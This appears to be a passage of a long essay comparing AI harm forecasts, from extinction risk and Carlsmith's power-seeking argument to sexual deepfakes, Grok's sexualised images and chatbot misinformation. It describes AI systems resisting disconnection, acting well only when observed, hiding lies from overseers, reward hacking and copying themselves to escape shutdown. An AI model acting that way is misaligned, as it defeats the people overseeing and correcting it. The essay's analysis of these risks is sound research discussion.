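The critics warned of undocumented harms themselves, but they can still object to warnings of extinction without contradiction. They can say that the warnings of 2021 had good evidence behind them and that warnings of extinction do not. The accusation that they have no right to object holds only against someone who accepts the strict rule, and none of the leading critics states that rule.

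The accusation has more force against people who dismiss a forecast because it resembles science fiction. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell of "Stochastic Parrots"), who in a 2023 debate called the idea that AI might end humanity "just science fiction", and Meredith Whittaker, who called it a "ghost story". Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathizes with the people who fear catastrophe, replies that somebody in 1920 would have said the same about a moon landing in 1969, and somebody in 2017 about GPT-4.

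*Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, a post on an internet forum, argues that the harms critics study also appeared in science fiction before they happened. In a short story from 1958, a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition and wins. In 2022, an image made with the generator Midjourney won a ribbon at the Colorado State Fair. In another story from 1958, the authorities put a man under house arrest because a computer has predicted a murder, which the post compares to predictive policing. The post calls the science-fiction objection an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning a standard that people apply only to claims they already reject. Some of the parallels are loose. For algorithmic bias, the post cites a comic about robots that discriminate by the colour of their casings. One reader also denied that AI art was a harm.

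Another reader of the post offered a better interpretation of the objection. People who say "science fiction" usually mean that there is no clear sign of the event approaching and no obvious path to it through things we understand, not that events in fiction never happen. They conclude that anyone who thinks the event is imminent has probably taken fiction as a guide. Many stories feature teleporters and faster-than-light ships, for example, but nobody is about to build either. On this interpretation, the objection is about missing evidence, so a list of stories that came true does little to answer it.

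Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that people use the term "AI" as if it named a coherent set of technologies that exist or soon will, when it does not. If she is right, a prediction that "AI" will kill everyone is too vague to assess. A forecaster can answer her by describing a particular kind of system and the steps by which it would cause harm, as she and her co-authors did for language models in 2021.

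## The case that these forecasts differ in kind from catastrophe forecasts

Critics who trust their own early warnings about generative AI but not forecasts of extinction defend the distinction by arguing that the early warnings extended familiar abuses to a cheaper tool. Swindlers and propagandists were already at work in 2021, and the first language models good enough to help them already existed, whereas forecasts of extinction started from a machine that nobody had built.

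In Scientific American, Bender and Hanna contrast wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography with "the fantasy of all-powerful machines". Bender still makes this distinction, telling National Geographic that current tools share little with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a group of three Montreal researchers and a Google vice president, put the point more carefully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They wrote that people can and should forecast AI's near-term harms, but that the unknowns "grow exponentially" further out. They thought extinction by a rogue AI possible but very unlikely, because it would require technologies and economic arrangements that do not exist.

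### Where researchers drew the line

Some researchers had already limited their work in a similar way. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, described 21 risks, from stereotypes to help with writing computer viruses. They left out risks that would need capabilities "several step changes beyond the state-of-the-art" or that depend on superintelligence. In their 2023 guide to evaluating generative AI, Solaiman and colleagues covered only impacts that had already been documented or that "directly follow from current and emerging methods".

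Both groups limited their scope to areas where they thought they could give useful advice, and did not judge what they left out to be baseless. Weidinger and colleagues also excluded the working conditions of people who label training data, which are not speculative, and models that combine language with images. For some of the long-term risks, they referred readers to work by one of their co-authors, Zachary Kenton. Solaiman and colleagues excluded the harms of generative systems built into cars and military drones.

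### Lazar's technological horizon

Seth Lazar gives a reason for such a boundary in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He defines the technological horizon as the limit of the possible worlds we can reasonably understand from what we know about present AI systems and present social, political and economic structures. Forecasters who let those structures vary have to invent a whole society before asking what AI would do to it. If they imagine a purely hypothetical AI system, they have few rules to constrain their guesses, and researchers cannot adjust that system to make it safer.

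Within the horizon, Lazar wants conditional claims about particular hazards. His main example is the language model agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks without direct supervision. He argues that if such agents become reliable and enter an economy dominated by a few large platform companies, they will tend to concentrate power further. He does not predict whether they will become reliable.

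Lazar suspects that transformative AI, by which he means AI that has unprecedented capabilities and rapidly changes nearly every part of society, lies inside the horizon, although he criticises much of the theory of extinction risk for assuming that superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of the world it entered. He finds a similar fault in people who predicted that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions by itself.

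His reasons are that transformative AI could well arrive within a decade, that the companies now in the lead will probably build it, and that its design will resemble that of existing models. He reduces the dispute to whether transformative AI will come from systems similar to today's in the relevant ways, and whether the rest of the world will look much the same when it arrives. Anyone who answers yes to both questions should agree with him.

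The second reason is persuasive because it means there are particular firms to influence. The argument from design is weaker. Lazar says transformative AI will resemble current models at least as closely as R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, resembles GPT-2. But knowing how GPT-2 worked in 2019 would not have let anyone predict what R1 could do. Lazar himself recalls that in mid-2022 many people thought real competence with language would require human-level general intelligence. The horizon evidently moves, so a forecast beyond it in 2021 could have been within it by 2025.

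### Four tests

Critics' reasons for trusting some forecasts over others suggest four tests. A forecaster should be able to point to a working mechanism, people with a known motive, a precedent in older technology, and precursors that have already appeared. Two forecasts from 2021 show how differently forecasts can fare on these tests.

The first is the warning that language models would make disinformation cheaper and more effective. "Stochastic Parrots" raised a version of it about extremists' message boards. Weidinger and colleagues described the risk more fully and labelled it "anticipated" rather than "observed".

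The second comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, that make plans, and that understand how power would help them carry those plans out. He argued that by 2070:

1. Developers will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost.
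2. They will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power and do enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

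Each step assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. If each of six steps is 60% likely, the total is just under 5%. Carlsmith's estimate was also about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He called the figure subjective and highly unstable, but he gave a date and a probability, which the one-sentence statement on extinction lacks.

A propagandist in 2021 could have asked GPT-3 for hundreds of passages and picked the best. A college student had already used it to write a blog post that reached the top of Hacker News, a site where programmers share links, and few readers noticed that a machine had written it. It was less certain that such text would lead to the wider harms forecast. Weidinger and colleagues feared polarisation and a loss of shared knowledge, but admitted that it was hard to assess what existing disinformation campaigns had achieved.

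Carlsmith argues that money, computers and influence help with almost any aim, so a planning system with a faulty aim would have reason to acquire them. He imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its aims, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That harm would be limited, but the system would become far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its planning or resisted engineers who tried to disconnect it. Nobody could observe this mechanism in 2021 because no such system existed. Carlsmith named the step from faulty aims to acquiring such resources as one of the places where his abstractions were most likely to mislead.

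The catastrophe forecast is at least as strong on motive. Many people want to spread disinformation, but Weidinger and colleagues thought it unclear whether those people had any incentive to pay for language models when simpler methods were available. Some experts expected hired writers to remain cheaper. Carlsmith's argument requires companies and governments to want profit, power or a lead over their rivals, and to trust a system that has behaved well in tests, but it does not require anyone to want a disaster. He conceded that drug companies also compete without abandoning safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability restrain them.

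The disinformation forecasts had an obvious precedent, since bots were already posting text in bulk and a language model would do the same job in better prose. Automated submissions swamped an American public consultation on internet regulation in 2017, and by one estimate bots posted about a fifth of all tweets about the 2016 presidential election.

People usually support forecasts of catastrophe by citing the power of humans over chimpanzees, which is not a technological precedent. Carlsmith called the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are smarter than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Also, people will design AI, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans.

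In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used several sets of comparable past events to estimate the odds of human extinction by 2070, with results from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff regards this as a "non-speculative case for concern". But the highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest, so the result depends mostly on which past events the forecaster treats as comparable.

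The student's blog post counts as a precursor of machine-made disinformation because it fooled real readers. Carlsmith's examples come from games and simulations. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The players learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Another system earned rewards for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, and it drove in circles hitting the same ones. Weidinger and colleagues describe programs that learned to deceive each other in negotiations, though no one had designed them to.

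These are small instances of grabbing resources, pursuing the wrong aim and deceiving, but none involves people losing power, even on a small scale. Carlsmith pointed out that it was unclear how much the AI agents playing hide-and-seek planned, and that their trainers had not tried to discourage them from taking resources.

In 2021, the disinformation forecast had much stronger support than catastrophe forecasts on precedent and clearly stronger support on mechanism and precursors, but not on motive. The evidence of precursors to catastrophe has grown since.

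### Would there be time to act?

Even someone who gives catastrophe forecasts some weight might think it safe to wait, because the danger would be visible in advance. Richards and colleagues argue this from past cases in which one species wiped out another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. AI can do none of these by itself, they say, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligent system would have reason to keep its suppliers alive until machines could run the mines, ships, factories and power stations without them.

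Building an economy like that would take a long time, and each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint. Richards and colleagues support some research on the risk, but they conclude that governments need not make it a global priority yet because people will know in advance when it is becoming credible.

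In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the checkpoints into those before and those after the arrival of superintelligence. They argue that the later ones would be too late, because the system could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, hack into weapons and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. Much of this follows from their definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. Their reply is weaker if the system is better than people at only some tasks. Carlsmith, who was worried about these more limited systems, warned against assuming that they would have every ability that physics allows.

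Swoboda and colleagues are more convincing about the period before superintelligence. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree not to. Developers have trouble predicting what abilities a new model will have, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the institute.)

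Carlsmith had also doubted that warnings would be enough. Developers might correct only the behaviour they could see. If they penalised a system for lying, it might learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so warnings might become rarer while the danger grew. And some companies would continue despite the warnings. Scientists calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when Carlsmith wrote.

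His point about rarer warnings makes the forecast harder to test, since a long period without warnings would be as consistent with a hidden problem as with a solved one. It also exposes a gap in the checkpoints argument, because people would almost certainly notice a country automating all its mines and factories, but they might see no sign that a model had learned to behave well only under observation.

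### Kind or degree

A forecast can partially pass any of the four tests, which suggests that the tests separate stronger evidence from weaker evidence rather than two kinds of claim. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede this about precedent, calling the lack of past cases comparable to extinction by AI "a matter of degree, not kind". They describe a spectrum that runs from coin tosses, where experience is a very reliable guide, through car accidents to political events such as a country leaving the eurozone, with extinction by AI further along.

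The limits that researchers set on their own work are also matters of degree. Applying the phrase "several step changes" requires counting steps, and some of the forecasts Weidinger and colleagues included were a step ahead of what was common at the time. For example, they warned that a model might keep up a personal correspondence with a scam victim, when most scammers automated only the opening message.

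The tests also don't put all the catastrophe forecasts on one side. Richards and colleagues accept that AI in control of a nuclear arsenal could kill millions of people, and they think a crude, faulty system is more likely to do so than a superintelligent one. That forecast requires no new kind of machine, and the weapons already exist. By contrast, the warning that machine-made falsehoods could undermine democratic decision-making depends on a long chain of uncertain steps.

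GPT-3 existed in 2021 and the strategic planners Carlsmith described did not, which was a good reason to trust the disinformation forecast more. Someone who believes in a difference in kind can argue that this is where it lies, since a system either exists or it doesn't. But then a forecast would change kind on the day engineers finished the system, even if its wording stayed the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this difference of degree is large enough to justify different treatment. Critics who share their reasoning can dismiss a catastrophe forecast made in 2021, but they have to reconsider it whenever a mechanism starts to work or a new precursor appears.

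## Sexual deepfakes

People were already making sexual deepfakes of women without their consent when the first warnings appeared. The forecasters still had to predict how far the practice would spread, how easy it would become and whom it would reach. "Stochastic Parrots" dealt only with text, so most of the credit for these forecasts belongs to a journalist and two law professors.

### From a Reddit forum to a law review

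Late in 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous women. Samantha Cole, a reporter for VICE's technology site Motherboard, brought them to wider attention on 11 December in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked* (Cole, 2017). She described a video that put the actress Gal Gadot's face on another woman's body, and warned that faking believable videos of people would soon be "trivially easy".

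The Daily Dot reported that another Reddit forum already collected fake celebrity pornography, in the form of pictures in which users had pasted stars' faces onto the bodies of adult models. The man had found a way to do this in video, using a program that learned a face from hundreds of images and swapped it in.

By mid-January 2018, other users had built FakeApp, which ran the program for people who could not run it themselves, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. VICE reported in another article that some users shared fake videos of high school girlfriends and other private citizens. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019).

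Two months later, somebody used a fake video against Rana Ayyub, an investigative journalist in Mumbai who had criticised India's ruling party. AI Incident Database's *Rana Ayyub* dates the attack to 20 April. She told The World (2019) that a man on WhatsApp warned her he was about to send something disturbing. She watched three or four frames, saw that it was pornography with her image "morphed in it", and froze. The video spread across social media, strangers offered to pay her for sex, and she went to hospital with the effects of stress.

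The database classes the video as AI-generated, although "morphed" could also describe a video made with older editing software. The distinction may have mattered little to Ayyub. A month after the attack, she wrote in *In India, Journalists Face Slut-Shaming and Rape Threats* (2018) that an apparently coordinated campaign had been using manipulated images and rape threats against her for several years.

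The fullest early forecast was *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018), which was posted as a draft on 21 July 2018 and published in final form by the *California Law Review* in 2019. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron were law professors in Texas and Boston, and Citron was also vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against the sharing of intimate images without consent. They covered fraud, elections and national security as well as sexual abuse. They treated pornography as the use that had already arrived, and warned that the technology would spread far beyond it.

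| Part of the forecast | Already on record in July 2018 | Still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A forum with more than 100,000 users | Rapid spread to the general public |
| Targets | Film stars, former girlfriends, a classmate, Ayyub | That most victims would be female |
| Ease of use | FakeApp, which needed many pictures and some patience | Simple tools for people with no expertise |
| Damage | Ayyub's account of her own experience | Profound psychological harm and lost jobs among victims generally |

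In their final version, Chesney and Citron (2019) mention events that happened after the draft, so they may have added some of the detail later. They gave no figures and no date beyond "sooner rather than later". They wrote about the stigma of nude images for women and girls, but made no separate prediction about children in their discussion of sexual exploitation.

### Why they expected it to spread

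Chesney and Citron based their forecast on abuse that was already happening. They expected most victims of sexual deepfakes to be female because most victims of cyberstalking and of intimate pictures shared without consent were female. They cited a 2017 American study in which women were 1.7 times as likely as men to have had such pictures shared or to have been threatened with it. They also quoted a Reddit user who asked how to make a pornographic video of his ex-girlfriend from photographs, and a Discord user who said he had made a "pretty good" video of a girl from his high school, using about 380 pictures from her social media accounts.

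Chesney and Citron's second reason was that deepfakes would become cheaper and easier to make. Making one requires no scarce material that governments could guard, as they guard plutonium and enriched uranium to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It requires only knowledge that academics want to publish and companies want to sell. They concluded that the ability to make deepfakes would spread "no matter what efforts are made to safeguard it", as the ability to alter photographs had with Photoshop.

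In March 2018 a *New York Times* reporter used FakeApp to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt's body. He supplied 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, but the result was still only semi-realistic.

The third reason was that the law would do little to stop anyone. A victim in the United States who wanted to sue had to identify a creator who might be anonymous or abroad, then pay for a case that could draw more attention to the video. Copyright law would help her only if she had taken the original photograph. The right of publicity, which protects people from the commercial use of their likeness, would rarely apply to a former boyfriend who wanted revenge rather than money. She had better prospects suing for defamation or intentional infliction of emotional distress.

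The victim of a sexual deepfake usually could not sue the website that hosted it. Section 230, an American law from 1996, protects online platforms from most civil claims over what their users post. Chesney and Citron described how broadly courts had applied it. A man impersonated Michael Herrick on the dating app Grindr and gave out Herrick's address, and more than 1,000 men came to his home demanding sex. Grindr refused to deal with Herrick's complaints, and a court dismissed his suit because of Section 230. Congress did not make publishing sexual deepfakes a federal crime until the Take It Down Act of 2025.

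Within nine months of the first Reddit videos, the forecast therefore had support from a working mechanism, people with an obvious motive, a precedent in older forms of abuse, and early cases with actual victims. The uncertain part was how much the abuse would grow, and Chesney and Citron had made few firm claims about that.

### Counting videos

Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold software for detecting deepfakes, made the first well-known count of deepfake videos. In June and July 2019, Ajder and colleagues found 14,678 of them online, 84% more than the company had found the previous December. They classed 96% of the videos as pornographic. The four largest deepfake pornography sites had received more than 134 million views.

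The 96% figure depends on where the researchers looked. They used Google and links from forums to find websites that specialised in deepfake pornography, and counted 13,254 videos on them. They found another 802 by searching ten mainstream pornography sites, mostly for the word "deepfake". For other kinds of deepfake, they searched three smaller video sites by keyword. On YouTube, they counted only channels that mainly published deepfakes, because a keyword search returned too many videos *about* deepfakes. In total, they found roughly 600 videos that were not pornographic.

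All these methods find videos that are openly labelled as fake. They would miss a fake passed off as real, or one that a man sent privately to his former girlfriend's employer. The 96% is therefore the share of pornography among openly labelled deepfake videos on public websites, and does not measure how many women were victims or how much of the damage from deepfakes was sexual. Ajder and colleagues also included two sites where some of the videos may not have involved AI. They largely skipped the dark web and looked little beyond the English-speaking internet, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Two academics told the magazine that a university should do the next count.

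Ajder and colleagues found that every person whose sex they could establish in the pornographic videos was a woman, which fits the forecast about women. This finding rested on 7,144 videos from five sites, as Cox reported for VICE. The researchers also found that 99% of the people depicted were actresses or musicians, which seems to count against the forecast that ordinary women would be targets.

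But the second result is largely an artefact of the method. Ajder and colleagues took names from the videos' pages and titles, then looked up each person's profession in Wikidata, a public database that mostly covers well-known people. Private women would seldom have an entry, so the search would have found few of them even if the sites had featured many.

### The nudify apps

While Deeptrace was counting videos, an anonymous team released a much simpler tool, DeepNude, on 23 June 2019. It replaced the clothes in a photograph of a woman with a generated naked body. This took 30 seconds and one photograph, whereas one of the commercial face-swapping services that Ajder and colleagues examined required two days and 250 photographs. The licensed version of DeepNude cost $50. The software did not work on pictures of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

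Cole reported on DeepNude four days after its release, and the rush of visitors knocked its website offline. The makers withdrew the app, announcing that "the world is not ready for DeepNude", but other people were already distributing copies. In July the makers sold the business for $30,000. DeepNude's audience figures come from the sale listing, which claimed 95,464 active users in June, and the sellers had a reason to exaggerate.

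DeepNude arrived eleven months after Chesney and Citron posted their draft, and closely resembled the simple tool they had predicted. Similar services followed. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites news reports that people had used apps such as Telegram to make fake nude images of more than 680,000 women. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes a 4chan board where people request sexual images of real individuals and other users make them, and concludes that the problem extends far beyond celebrities. Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow wrote in *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse* (May 2026) that the abuse had soared because realistic images now took very little technical skill.

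Video sites grew too. By 2023 one forum, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people. That was nearly three times as many videos as Deeptrace had found in 2019 across all the sites it examined.

### Asking people

Estimating what share of the population has suffered this abuse requires surveys, because counts of videos and app users do not show it. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, conducted by the polling company YouGov in May and June 2023. Umbach works at Google, and most of the other researchers were at universities in Australia and the United States.

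Overall, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them. The figure was highest in Australia, at 3.7%. Of all respondents, 1.8% admitted doing one of these things to someone else. Viewing was more common, as 6.2% had seen deepfake pornography of a celebrity and 2.9% had seen it of an ordinary person.

An earlier survey found a much higher rate. In 2019 Flynn and colleagues surveyed 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and 14.1% reported abuse involving deepfake or digitally altered images, according to *Behind the Deepfake*. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Flynn and colleagues included any digital alteration, even crude Photoshop edits. Umbach and colleagues counted people as victims only if they said the altered material was a deepfake video, which excludes the still images that nudify apps produce.

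Even the lower figure could be too low or too high. Many victims never learn that a fake exists, especially if it circulates in a closed group. But if one respondent in a hundred reported being a victim by mistake, nearly half the reported cases would be false. Surveys of rare experiences always have this weakness, and YouGov's checks for bots and careless answers can reduce it but not remove it.

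More men than women said someone had made deepfake pornography of them (1.6% against 0.7%), and men were about twice as likely to report threats. The difference in reports of sharing was too small to be reliable. These results are hard to reconcile with Deeptrace's finding that every victim was a woman. Umbach and colleagues suggest that criminals blackmail men in private with fakes that never reach a public website, while the actresses and singers in the public videos are unlikely to answer surveys. If they are right, the prediction that most victims would be female was correct for videos on public websites but possibly wrong for blackmail.

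Deepfakes were also still a small part of image-based sexual abuse. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), almost a quarter of respondents across several countries reported such abuse. Threats to share intimate images were the most common kind, and digitally altered images were the least common.

All these surveys took place before a large social network offered the tool to its own users.

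### Grok

On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, made by Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. Grok has an account on Musk's social network X, where users could reply to anyone's photograph and ask for changes. Many asked it to undress women and children, and it posted the results in public. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok published more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

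Two groups estimated how many of these images were sexual. Conger and colleagues, reporters at *The New York Times*, ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model that detected women and another that detected sexual images, then checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images from an eleven-day period as sexualised. From this it estimated that about three million of the period's 4.6 million images were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group was not neutral, since Musk had sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X, but the newspaper's separate count supports the order of magnitude.

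The sample was so large that sampling error has almost no effect on the estimate of three million, but the definition has a large effect. The group counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This would include a picture an adult requested of himself in swimming trunks, or one of an invented woman in a bikini. The total therefore estimates sexualised images, and the number that showed real people without their consent must be lower by an unknown amount.

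A stricter count from the first day of the surge was far lower. Indicator reported that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated material, conservatively estimated about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December. The campaign group's total averages 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Chance matters more here because 101 is a small number, and the true total could plausibly lie between about 19,000 and 28,000 even if the group classified every image correctly. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove sexual images of children from the internet, said people had also used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11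 to 13.

The best evidence about ordinary targets comes from AI Forensics, a European research group. Its report *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 of Grok's images from the week of 25 December, without selecting for content. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that public figures appeared in only 6% of the whole sample, and that 95% of the messages mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts. Some of the remaining images must show people who do not exist, but Conger and colleagues found everyday users of X, as well as influencers and actresses, among the women in the altered pictures.

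X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January and later barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothes. AI Forensics found that by 13–14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%. However, Grok's own app and website could still produce far more explicit pictures.

Chesney and Citron had predicted easy-to-use tools and wide distribution, but they discussed platforms as places where users would post fakes made elsewhere. In January 2026, the platform's own software made the images and published them, often directly below the victim's photograph.

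### A new harm or more of an old one

The lead times depend heavily on the level of documentation.

| Level of documentation | Evidence | After Cole, December 2017 | After Chesney and Citron, July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated capability | The first Reddit videos, late 2017 | None | None |
| Recorded case, celebrity | The Gadot video, December 2017 | None | None |
| Recorded case, private person | Former girlfriends on Reddit, by February 2018 | At most 2 months | None |
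| Measured prevalence, videos | Deeptrace's report, September 2019 | 21 months | 14 months |
| Measured prevalence, people | Umbach and colleagues, February 2024 | 74 months | 67 months |
| Measured effect | None of these studies | Not reached | Not reached |

Using Flynn and colleagues' broader definition, one could date the measured prevalence among people to 2022 instead, when they published. Changing the definition does not help with the last row, which requires researchers to separate the harm AI added from what abusers would have done with Photoshop, real photographs or threats. That is hard even in Ayyub's case, because her harassers had used manipulated images for years before the video. The jump in Grok's output after 31 December is strong evidence that an easy-to-use tool on a busy website multiplies the number of images, but it does not show how many more women lost work, left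 the internet or became ill.

Cole, Chesney and Citron predicted the growth of a harm they had already seen. Cole wrote in a headline that the fake pornography was "here", and by the time Chesney and Citron posted their draft, the victims included private individuals as well as famous people. All three were right about the direction of growth and the reasons for it, although anyone who had watched Photoshop spread could have made a similar guess.

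This makes sexual deepfakes a weaker counterexample to the documented-harm rule than they first seem. An official who required only a recorded case could have supported a law in the summer of 2018 without relying on any forecast. An official who wanted to know what share of people had been victims would have had to wait until at least 2022. One who required a measured effect would have found none in these studies, even after Grok published millions of images.

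## Misinformation and elections

Warnings about AI and misinformation contained three forecasts that people often treated as one. The first was that models would mistakenly state falsehoods to people who asked honest questions. The second was that propagandists would use models to cut their costs. The third was that synthetic text, sound and video would distort elections or destroy the trust people need to argue from the same facts. People who combine these forecasts can call the warnings vindicated because a chatbot invented a court case, or refuted because the 2024 presidential election went ahead normally. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz treated them as refuted when he listed election deepfakes among AI's false alarms.

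### Falsehoods stated by mistake

Weidinger and colleagues explained in 2021 that language models would get facts wrong because they learn which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence may be false. A model that has learned from "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may rate "Leila owns a cat" as fairly likely, so errors would persist even if developers removed every falsehood from the training text. Some true sentences also look almost the same as their opposites, and researchers had found that Google's BERT could not reliably distinguish sentences like "birds can fly" from "birds cannot fly".

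They concluded that making models larger would not fully solve the problem. They based this partly on a 2020 paper in which Alexander Koller and Emily Bender, a harms critic, argued that a model trained only on text has no link to the world the text describes.

The evidence in 2021 came mostly from tests. In one, medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it answered "I think you should". Cases with real victims followed once the public could use chatbots. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts.

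In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a good measurement of how often AI assistants give flawed answers about the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from four assistants and found a significant problem in 45% of them and a major inaccuracy in 20%. Developers have released much better models since, so the current rates are probably lower.

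Voters in the American midterm elections of November 2026 had more accurate help from chatbots, at least on practical matters. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who asked chatbots when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Some models refused to answer. The answers he received were mostly about 92 to 95% accurate, but they were consistently worse in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

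Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that he and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots with common falsehoods, including conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines. The chatbots consistently disputed these claims, but most could not recognise AI-generated pictures, sound or video, even when they had produced the material themselves.

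Chatbots that are 95% accurate can still mislead many people. Weidinger and colleagues argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to depend on the more accurate model. According to a Pew Research Center survey that Bode and Groome cite, 8% of American adults used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, which is roughly 21 million people. If each had asked one question about how to vote, and chatbots had answered with the 95% accuracy that Greene found, more than a million people would have received a wrong answer. Many of the errors would have been trivial, and some of these people would otherwise have asked someone who was also misinformed.

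The forecast that models would state falsehoods by mistake was correct. It rested on a known mechanism, and within about four years researchers had documented individual cases and found that such errors were common. They did not measure the effect on society, such as how many people missed a vote or took the wrong medicine because of a chatbot.

### Cheaper propaganda

OpenAI gave the best-known early warning about propaganda in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version. It said people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or fill social media with fake posts. It released larger versions in stages over nine months, and when it published the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. That was weak evidence of safety, because outsiders had only the smaller versions for most of that period.

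In May 2019, Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced Grover, a model that could write a whole news article from a headline in the style of a chosen publication. People rated articles from propaganda sites 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's rewritten versions 2.42. Grover was also the best tool for detecting its own articles, with 92% accuracy, so Zellers and colleagues argued that publishing a strong generator would help defenders detect such articles.

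Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who studied extremism at the Middlebury Institute, tested GPT-3 in 2020 and found that it could imitate extremist writing from only a few examples in the prompt. Earlier models had needed extra training on such writing first. As Bender and colleagues note, every sample that McGuffie and Newhouse published came from the first or second attempt, so a recruiter would not have had to discard much unusable text.

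In 2021, Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tested GPT-3 on propagandists' tasks, from rewording a message to stirring up conflict between social groups. They also surveyed about 1,700 Americans. People who read five short messages against sanctions on China, written by GPT-3 and selected by humans, were twice as likely to oppose sanctions as people who read none. The readers gave their opinions immediately and saw no opposing messages, so the survey showed only that such messages could persuade people under those conditions.

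The warnings about cheap propaganda came mainly from a laboratory, computer scientists and security researchers, and harms critics adopted them later. Bender and her co-authors took their example of extremist recruitment from McGuffie and Newhouse, and added that machine-written text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. They also worried about ordinary uses, such as services that write students' term papers, and mentioned a GPT-3 bot that somebody had already deployed on Reddit.

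By March 2023, critics of catastrophe forecasts already disagreed about which misinformation forecast to believe. Some doubted that propaganda was the main danger. In their reply to the pause letter that month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan classed malicious disinformation campaigns as a speculative risk and people's reliance on inaccurate tools as a real one.

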